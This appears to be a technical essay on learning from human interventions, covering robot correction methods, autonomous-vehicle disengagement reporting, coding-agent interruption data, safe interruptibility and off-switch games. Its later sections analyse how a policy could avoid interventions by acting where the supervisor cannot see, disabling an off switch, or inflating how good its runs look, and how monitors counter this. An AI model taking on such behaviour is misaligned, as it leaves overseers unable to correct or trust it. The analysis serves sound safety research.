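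The person's correction still had a higher Q* than the robot's action in most cases, from 52% to 70% depending on the participant. But a method that copies every correction would also copy many actions that were worse than what the robot was about to do.

People also tended to choose different actions from those the robot eventually learned. In the same states, the final policy's actions had values at least as high as the human ones, although people and policies both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. The paper attributes this to people and policies settling on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. That is plausible, but the values alone cannot establish it, because clumsy control with a 3D mouse would produce the same difference in values.

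### A model of when people intervene

The paper turns its first finding into a simulated supervisor. The probability of an intervention at step t is

- α, if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ;
- β, otherwise.

Here k is the number of steps over which the supervisor judges progress, and δ is the threshold below which progress counts as stalled. The researchers tried values of k from 1 to 32 and of δ from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the pair that best predicted people's interventions across all tasks and participants, which was k = 9 and δ = −0.158.

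A negative threshold is odd for a model of stalled progress. If a robot stays still, V* changes by zero, which is above −0.158, so the fitted model does not count this as a stall. A stall would require V* to fall from, say, 0.5 to 0.34 within nine steps, which with γ = 0.99 means the task has become about 38 steps longer. Dropping an object might do that. The fitted model therefore predicts interventions in response to setbacks, and it would give a robot idling at the dock the same chance of an intervention as one working well. People may be less patient with idling than this implies, but the model is not evidence that their interventions rule out waiting.

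It predicts individual interventions poorly, though better than the alternatives. On held-out human data, 17.5% of the interventions it predicted were real, and it predicted 60.6% of the real ones. The figures were 11.4% and 44.9% for a model that evaluates single actions, and 8.4% on both measures for random guessing at the human intervention rate.

The researchers were more interested in whether the model could tell them which algorithms work with real people. Four participants supervised training with six algorithms on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. They then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors and measured the agreement by Spearman's rank correlation,

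ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of algorithms and d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks. The progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly, so ρ = 1.0. Swapping two neighbours would have reduced it to 0.94.

A random ranking of the six algorithms would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching, but the six are not very different from one another. Two are Q-OIL with and without a term for imitating corrections, and a third, BC+RL, is Q-OIL with its bonus set to zero. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time available, so their order may depend on small differences. If any sensible supervisor model would put the three versions of Q-OIL at the top and HIL-SERL and RLIF at the bottom, only 12 orders remain, and the chance of matching by luck is 1 in 12.

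The tuning matters less than it might seem, because the researchers fitted the model to the timing of interventions, not to the ranking. Still, the people in both studies used the same kind of interface on similar tasks. A more convincing test would use new tasks, new people and algorithms unrelated to Q-OIL.

### Rewarding the corrections

Because corrections are useful but unreliable, the Q-OIL algorithm treats them as suggestions about what to try. It keeps a reward for completing the task and adds a small bonus b to every step under human control, whereas RLIF gives no reward for those steps.

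A bonus for being corrected could teach the robot to get itself corrected, as happened in the preliminary experiment by Peng and colleagues. Suppose b = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and a person keeps control for 20 steps. The discounted bonuses add up to about 1.8, which is more than the reward of 1 for completing the task. Temporal-difference learning would pass this value back to the mistakes that led to the takeover. Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics with different targets:

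| Critic | Target |
|---|---|
| Task critic | r + γQ_task(s′, a′) |
| Optimistic critic | r + bh + γQ_task(s′, a′) |

Here h is 1 if the person was in control and 0 otherwise. The policy follows the optimistic critic, but both critics use the task critic to estimate the value of future steps. The bonus therefore raises the value of the person's action by 0.1 and adds nothing to the targets for the steps before it. In simulation, success was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, it fell as the bonus grew.

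The paper argues that the bonus fades by itself, because people intervene less as the policy improves and bonus steps make up a shrinking share of the data. It fades slowly because old corrections stay in the replay buffer. If people control 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps and none afterwards, those steps still make up 2% of the data at step 100,000.

Q-OIL performed best in the study with four participants and needed the fewest interventions. On three tasks with a real arm, its success rate was 10% to 50% higher than the baselines', with almost 30% less human effort. Q-OIL was also used to fine-tune a vision-language-action model on two tasks for a two-armed robot. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials, while with BC+RL it never did. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of 10 trials with Q-OIL, against 30% with BC+RL. Only one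 person supervised the three single-arm tasks, and with only ten trials, chance could have had a large effect on the coffee-bean results.

Q-OIL selects the policy by task reward and never penalises the robot for causing an intervention. Interventions become rarer because the robot gets better at the task.

### Reaction time

People also need time to act once they have noticed a problem, about two seconds in the study by Liu and colleagues.

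Engineers can compensate for the driver's reaction time by applying the correction to earlier steps. Suppose the safety driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and the car makes ten decisions a second. Engineers could then label the 15 steps before the takeover with actions that change gradually from what the car did to what the driver did. Halfway through, the label would be to brake about half as hard as the driver eventually did. The car would learn to start braking earlier and more gently, although the original log contains no example of this. The method works if the later action would also have suited the earlier state. Braking usually would, but swerving round an obstacle half a second too soon could make the car hit something else.

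People also take over late when progress stalls. If a driver sees a mistake but reacts slowly, engineers can try to move the correction back to that mistake. But a person who takes over after nine unproductive steps may not have objected to any one of them, so there may be no single step to move the correction to.

### Disengagement reports in California

Outside the laboratory, people usually know the number of interventions but not the policy's value function. California has required companies that test automated vehicles to report such counts since 2014. The former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, required a company to start keeping the data as soon as it received a testing permit. It defined a *disengagement* as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take control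 immediately for safety. For a driverless car, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

This definition leaves out takeovers that happen because the car is slow, lost or uncomfortable. It also depends on someone's judgement of what safety required, so a company with cautious drivers could report more disengagements than one with relaxed drivers and the same software.

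The reports for December 2024 to November 2025 cover more than 9 million test miles. They exclude private roads, other states, simulation and all driving under a deployment permit, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The last exclusion removes a great deal of driving. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When a company moves the routes it understands best from testing to deployment, it removes those miles from its disengagement figures, which may then get worse even though the software has not. The DMV cautions that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

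On 28 April 2026, the department adopted new rules, which it announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some took effect at once and others follow in stages. They end disengagement reports and require companies to report these instead:

| What companies report | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failures | A malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably, including each time a test driver takes over in response |
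| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely |
| Hard braking, during testing only | On roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, the car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second |
| Distance | All miles driven in testing and deployment |

Companies must also report crashes, whichever permit they hold.

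A car immobilised in a traffic lane is like the robot that waits at the dock. It may not do anything dangerous enough to provoke a takeover, but it has stopped doing its job and is obstructing traffic. The California State Assembly notes that the department used to learn of these cases only from social media and news reports. Companies now have to report how many minutes the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

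The new categories do not continue the old series. If a test driver took over as a precaution when nothing had malfunctioned, the old definition counted it as a disengagement if safety required it, but the new one does not seem to count it as a system failure. Joining the two series could therefore show a sharp fall in 2026 that came entirely from the change in definition.

### Interruptions of coding agents

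Software agents that write and run code produce much larger records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) divides use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, into *turns* for analysis. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. People with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people about 9%.

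The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% among more experienced users may come from a change in how they supervise the agent. It probably doesn't mean that they became less satisfied or that the agent got worse. By default, the agent asked for approval before each action. New users let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad command before it runs, which does not count as an interruption, while a user who has switched off approvals has to interrupt. The total number of objections may therefore have stayed the same or even fallen.

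Many interruptions were not objections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came from people who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, much like the participants who took over from a stalled robot arm. But 19% came from people who already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. A learner that received −1 for each of these would be penalised when it was not at fault. The company used its own model to sort the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

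Developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) similarly reported intervening mainly when an agent departed from the intent, scope or direction of the task. Someone who reads only the agent's last command could not detect most of these departures.

The figures also depend heavily on what counts as an intervention. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They let the agent finish another 45.7%, then corrected it, rejected the result or reported a failure. Counting only interruptions would therefore leave out about ten of every eleven objections.

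The interruption rate was also a poor measure of code quality. It stayed between 3.5% and 5.2% whether the agent wrote all of the code in a session, some of it or none. But when the agent wrote nearly all of it, the code that people saved contained 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it themselves. People also kept more of the agent's work in those sessions, and Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean either that the work was better or that people checked it less carefully.

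### Why an intervention rate falls

If we ignore false alarms, the number of interventions per hour is

N × p × q,

where N is the number of occasions per hour on which the system could go wrong, p is the share of these that it handles unacceptably, and q is the share of its mistakes on which the supervisor acts. If a car meets 10 difficult situations an hour, handles 10% of them badly and has a driver who catches 90% of its mistakes, it causes 0.9 interventions an hour. Cutting any one of the three numbers to a third reduces this to 0.3.

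A better policy lowers p. Easier conditions lower N and often p. Attempting less work also lowers N. q falls when the supervisor trusts the system more, becomes less attentive, or is given a new rule to intervene less often. The policy may also change q by influencing the supervisor.

The intervention rate can fall even as the policy gets worse if driving conditions become easier, for example when a test fleet moves most of its driving from city streets to motorways.

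| | City miles | City takeovers | Motorway miles | Motorway takeovers | Takeovers per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 | 40 | 200 | 2 | 42 |
| After | 200 | 12 | 800 | 12 | 24 |

The overall rate falls by 43%, but the rate rises from 5 to 6 per 100 miles in the city and from 1 to 1.5 per 100 miles on motorways.

People may intervene less because they are paying less attention, even when the danger stays roughly constant. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked them to approve its commands. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a drop of about 70%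 with no improvement in the agent. Some of the drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who approve quickly get through more requests. Testers may also take less care than developers working on their own code.

In August 2026, Anthropic made a classifier the default check on each of the agent's actions on several of its plans, so a person no longer has to approve each one. People will refuse fewer actions for that reason alone, so the drop does not show that supervision has become worse. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 2.4% of those with the classifier and 6.3% of those with manual approval. These figures come from Anthropic and support its own product, and users had chosen which mode to work in.

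Other measures can sometimes help explain a falling intervention rate. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Less attention or easier work would not normally double success on hard tasks, so improvement in the agent probably explains part of the fall. Staff may also have learned to write better instructions or begun to trust the agent more.

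Each explanation predicts something that engineers can measure.

| Explanation | Measurement that would test it |
|---|---|
| Better policy | Run the old and new policies on the same set of situations, with judges who do not know which is which |
| Easier conditions | Record road type, weather or task difficulty, and compare rates within each category |
| More trust or less attention | Insert harmless test faults at random times and count how many the supervisor catches |
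| Changed rule | Apply the old and new rules to the same recordings |
| Less work attempted | Count completed tasks, refusals, idle time and distance |

Another way to estimate q is to review stretches without interventions, but this takes a lot of work. Suppose a driver takes over 90 times in 100 hours. Reviewers then watch 500 random ten-second clips without a takeover and find one that deserved a takeover. The 100 hours contain 36,000 such clips, so the best estimates are 72 missed faults and a q of about 56%. But one case in 500 is compatible with anything from 2 to 400 missed faults, or a q between 18% and 98%. Test faults give a more precise estimate for the same effort, provided they resemble the real ones.

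### Interventions per hour, per mile and per task

Even when conditions are identical and the supervisor is perfectly consistent, which system looks best can depend on the denominator of the intervention rate. Suppose three delivery vans each operate for 100 hours. Van A drives normally, Van B drives slowly and waits for very large gaps in traffic, and Van C takes long detours to stay on fast, simple roads.

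| Van | Interventions | Miles | Deliveries | Per hour | Per 100 miles | Per 100 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 10 | 300 | 150 | 0.10 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| C | 30 | 2,000 | 600 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Van B has the fewest interventions per hour, van C per mile and van A per delivery. A van can lower its hourly rate by standing still and its rate per mile by driving further than necessary. Neither lowers the rate per completed delivery, because idle hours and extra miles add no deliveries. That rate is therefore usually the best of the three for detecting a policy that avoids interventions by avoiding work. But a van can still lower it by accepting only easy addresses, and it is meaningful only if someone checks that the parcels arrived.

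Turns and sessions have the same weakness as hours. If experienced users give a coding agent jobs that take two minutes instead of one, the share of turns they interrupt can rise from 5% to 9% while interruptions per 100 minutes of work fall from 5 to 4.5. Counting interventions per task avoids this particular problem. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 proposed code changes by another coding agent and found that 58% involved no human intervention. Some of those changes may still have been bad, because a developer can ignore a proposal or close it without comment.

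The count in the numerator also hides differences between takeovers, since a touch on the brake and a ten-minute rescue both count as one. While learning to pack the bottle into the backpack, *Q-OIL*'s robot needed 17 takeovers and BC+RL's needed 36, a reduction of 53%. The share of time under human control was only 28% lower, at 18.1% for *Q-OIL* and 25.2% for BC+RL. If the two runs were equally long, *Q-OIL*'s takeovers therefore lasted about one and a half times as long on average. The count is useful for estimating how often a supervisor must be ready to step in, and the share of time for estimating how much work the supervisor has to do.

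## Policies that avoid interventions by affecting the supervisor

A policy can reduce interventions by behaving acceptably or by making the supervisor less likely or less able to intervene. Both score the same under the avoid-intervention objective, which counts only interventions. A supervisor's attention and trust also change for ordinary reasons, but in the second case the policy causes the change.

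### Behaviour the supervisor cannot see

Supervisors react to what they observe, which may be only part of what happens. Let P(o | s, a) be the probability that the supervisor observes o when the system takes action a in state s, and ψ(o) the probability that they intervene on observing o. Then

φ(s, a) = the sum of P(o | s, a) × ψ(o) over all observations o.

An action can have a low φ because it is acceptable, or because the supervisor sees nothing wrong with it.

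Suppose the delivery robot has a fourth action, a fast delivery through a part of the building the supervisor cannot see. The area is crowded, and collisions there lower the action's average true reward to −1. The supervisor never stops these deliveries, so they lie on the minimal-intervention face along with careful delivery and waiting. The gap between the best and worst true reward on the face grows from 1 to 2.

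A prior policy helps only if it rarely takes the unseen action. Suppose the prior delivers carefully 60% of the time, delivers fast in view 20%, delivers fast out of view 10%, and waits 10%. With a very small weight on the prior, RIFT, the method of Pronovost and colleagues, removes the fast deliveries in view and scales up the rest. The stop rate falls from 20% to zero, while unseen fast deliveries rise from 10% to 12.5%. They rise because the robot gets no signal against them, not because it has learned to hide.

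False alarms that depend on what the supervisor sees can break the tie in favour of the wrong action, just as accidental stops that happen only when the robot moves can. If the supervisor accidentally stops 2% of the actions they see, the worst action, the unseen delivery, is the only one that still has a stop probability of zero.

An action can also affect later supervision. Suppose one action would prevent all those accidental stops from the next step onwards. With γ = 0.99, it would prevent 0.02 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 1.98 expected discounted interventions. The objective would therefore favour this action even if it was certain to cause one stop, provided that its effect lasted. This conclusion is derived from the objective rather than observed in a robot, and a robot can learn such an action only if one is available and it tries it during training.

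### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to keep interruptions from biasing what a system learns. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work then earns an average of 0.5 per attempt, so the robot has a reason to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

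Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of as part of the task. During an interruption, a separate policy π_INT chooses the actions. The combined policy is

θI(s)π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s))π(a | s),

where I(s) indicates whether to interrupt in state s, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. A learner is *safely interruptible* if, for any I and any π_INT, there is some schedule with θ rising towards 1 under which its own policy π becomes optimal in the long run for a world without further interruptions.

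The schedule is necessary because the learner has to keep trying every action in every state. If someone always pulled it back from a cliff edge, it might never learn what the actions there are worth. One schedule in the paper is θ = 1 − c′/log t, where t is the number of steps and c′ is at most 1. With c′ = 1, the button would still fail on about 7% of presses after a million steps. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a real emergency stop, so the theorem is better read as a result about learning than as a button design.

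Whether a learner is safely interruptible depends on a detail of its update rule.

| Algorithm | Target for Q(s, a) | Next action a′ in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | The one with the highest estimated value |
| Sarsa | r + γQ(s′, a′) | The one actually executed, even if π_INT chose it |
| Safe Sarsa | r + γQ(s′, a′) | One drawn from the learner's own policy |

Q-learning is safely interruptible because its target uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent is then forced to do. Sarsa instead learns the value of the behaviour that occurs, including interruptions. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, an agent can earn 0.9 per step without interruption, or 1 per step on a route where interruptions sometimes force an action worth 0. With γ = 0.5, the first option is worth 1.8, and the second would be worth 2 if it were never interrupted. If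 at least half of the interruptions take effect, the value of the second option falls below 1.75, and Sarsa learns to choose the first. Safe Sarsa removes this bias by changing only how it picks a′, the next action used in its target.

RLIF has the opposite aim, since it uses interventions as penalties so that they will change the policy. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already written a correct reward for the task, so the agent doesn't need to learn from interruptions. RLIF has no task reward, so its learner has only interventions to learn from. Q-learning would not stop interventions from influencing the policy if engineers gave it RLIF's reward, because the −1 for an intervention is part of r in the target.

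Engineers might want a system to learn from some stops but not from others, such as those for rain or a fire drill. Deleting the interrupted runs is not a reliable way to do this, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is also likely to introduce a bias.

### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed such methods alongside Q-learning and Sarsa. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function to the usual decision process, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s if the agent's policy is π. This function can represent a damaged motor. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a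 supervisor who inspects how the agent would act in other states before letting it proceed.

They distinguish two ways a learner might gain by responding to such modifications. An *adversarial state incentive* favours moving to states where the modifications constrain the learner less. An *adversarial policy incentive* favours policies that avoid a modification at the current step, for instance by appearing acceptable to someone who inspects them.

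| What the algorithm optimises | Example | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward actually received | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Value if the best action always follows | Q-learning | No | No |
| Value if the agent's own next action follows | Virtual Sarsa, which uses the same update as Safe Sarsa | No | No |
| Value if the executed next action follows | Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |

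Evolution strategies try variations of a policy and keep those that earn more reward, so they account for anything that affects reward. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for modifications at future steps but chooses its current action as though that action will be carried out.

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small artificial task. An agent chooses whether to work in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time, at random, it gets the other one. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent receives a penalty of 3. The last column below is calculated from these payoffs, without discounting.

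| Learned by | Chosen setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| No algorithm (for comparison) | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

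Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their policies leave the flaw visible to the supervisor.

Ignoring modifications also has a drawback. In one grid world, the agent could disable an off switch. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. A learner that ignores a supervisor's overrides in this way also ignores damage to itself, unless the engineers record the two differently.

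These results were observed, but in tasks with only a handful of states and with supervision that the researchers had designed to be avoidable. The closest example from a richer environment is the Road Runner agent of Saunders and colleagues, which found a situation that its automated supervisor failed to recognise. That agent was pursuing game points, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent trained only with a penalty for interventions would find such situations.

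### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility makes a learner indifferent to interruptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a robot does better by leaving the decision to a person. The robot aims to maximise U, the value of its action to the human, but is uncertain what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human who knows U allows the action only if U is at least 0.

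Suppose the delivery robot proposes a new route that is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Taking it immediately is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.8 on average, because the human blocks the route when it is bad. In general, waiting is never worse than the other options if the human is rational, and it is strictly better if the robot also thinks the value U could be positive or negative.

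A fixed penalty c for each switch-off changes the calculation.

| Choice | Value without the penalty | Value with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Propose and wait | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2c |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Waiting now beats acting only if c is less than 2, which is the harm that the human would have prevented. For any belief about U, the advantage of waiting over acting is

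Pr(U < 0) × (average harm when U < 0 − c).

With a larger penalty, the robot does better by acting without asking. If the route has only a 0.4 chance of being good, the robot instead switches itself off once c exceeds 2/3. It then avoids the penalty by doing nothing, like the robot that waits at the dock.

If the robot receives only RLIF's reward, U no longer counts toward its payoff. Acting without asking and switching off are both worth 0, if neither draws a penalty. Waiting is worth minus the probability of a stop, so it is the worst choice whenever a stop is possible. In the original game, the human's decision is useful because it depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the switch were pressed at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. A fixed penalty counts every stop as a loss, including those that prevent harm.

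The robot also has less reason to wait for the human's decision when the human makes more mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), so a larger β means more mistakes. In the first example, without a penalty, waiting is worth about 0.54 for β = 1 but 0.39 for β = 2, slightly less than acting at once. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Making the robot more uncertain gives it more reason to wait, but too much uncertainty also makes it less useful.

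*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, again find that a system that maximises the human's utility leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about that utility. *The Oversight Game* (2025) instead derives the reason to defer from a learned reward, in a model with many states. That result allows for a reward that favours asking, but a penalty on every interruption counteracts such a reward.

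### Would a well-informed supervisor penalise this too?

A competent supervisor would also intervene when a system acted out of sight or weakened their ability to supervise it, but only if they could tell that this had happened. If φ were 1 for the unseen fast delivery, that action would leave the minimal-intervention face, just as the visible one did. But the problem arises because the supervisor lacks this information.

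*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses a related case, in which people compare completed runs that they have only partly observed. Each person judges a run by its expected return, given what they saw and what they believe about the rest. J_obs is the average of this apparent return over a policy's runs, and J is the policy's true return. Training on enough of these comparisons favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

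Let E⁺ be the average amount by which people overestimate a policy's runs, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

If training selects a worse policy over the best one, that policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be higher, so people either overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation *deceptive inflation* and lower underestimation *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up true reward to make a good impression. As used in this theorem, neither term implies intent.

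Suppose a visible careful delivery is worth 1. An unseen fast delivery has a true reward of −1, but the supervisor sees only that the parcel arrived early and, given their beliefs about how it got there, values the delivery at 1.2. When comparing the two, they would prefer the fast delivery. A more suspicious supervisor might value it at 0.8 and prefer the careful one. Stops might still not distinguish the two deliveries, because a supervisor with mild doubts may have no reason to press the button. A supervisor could instead stop everything they cannot see, but the robot would then have to avoid unseen routes even where careful delivery would be quicker, and so lose reward much as it does in overjustification.

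Lang and colleagues agree with the objection in one limiting case, which they call unrealistic. If people knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its effects, apparent and true returns would be equal even if those people observed nothing. In four toy cases where ordinary training failed, Lang and colleagues also gave the learner a correct model of what people see and believe. This led to the best policy in three cases, though they attribute one of these to luck. In the fourth, different true returns would have produced the same feedback, so more comparisons could not have helped.

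In the main example of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), an AI assistant does better by not always asking before it acts, even though it has the same goal as the person it helps and that person is rational. The person knows which of two operating systems a computer runs, and the assistant knows which system some code was written for. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. If it runs code for the older system without asking, the average rises to 1.75, because the person would sometimes have refused code that worked. The paper also reports that giving the supervisor a little more information does not always make a system defer more.

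Always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues construct cases where the human knows less than that, and giving the human more information makes the optimal assistant defer less, although the best achievable payoff never falls. Their model assumes that human feedback carries no penalty, so it does not cover an assistant that is penalized for interruptions. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines how an assistant's action can leave the human with a less informative view than another action would have.

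The most direct attempt to provide the missing information is a successor to the work of Lang and colleagues. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add a monitor that sees the full record of what an agent did. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims and gives a score of c for each correct report of deception. The agent loses λ times that score. If the verifier is perfect and an honest optimal policy exists, deception cannot be the agent's best response as long as

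λ × expected score > extra gain from evaluation error.

The unseen delivery that looks worth 1.2 but is worth −1 has an evaluation error of 2.2, so with c = 1, any λ above 2.2 satisfies the condition. In this case, a penalty above 0.2 would be enough to make the delivery look worse than a careful one. The guarantee can still hold when the verifier makes mistakes, if its average error on every claim is below c/2 and the remaining penalty is large enough. Larger errors could make a false report score better than a correct one.

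Li and colleagues tested the method on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They report that it mitigated deception 26.0% better than the strongest alternative in a role-playing task, and that models succeeded without deception more often in search and shopping tasks. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. This is evidence for the objection when the record is complete, but a monitor cannot find a collision that no camera or sensor recorded.

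A complete record of every run may not be necessary. Lang and colleagues suggest combining resource-intensive evaluations of everything that happened with less demanding ones based on partial views. In the delivery example with 2% false alarms, suppose engineers check a random share of the unseen deliveries and apply the usual penalty of 1 to each fast one. If they check 1%, the unseen delivery still has the lowest expected penalty. If they check more than 2%, careful delivery and waiting both have lower expected penalties than the unseen delivery, and the choice between them again depends on the selector.
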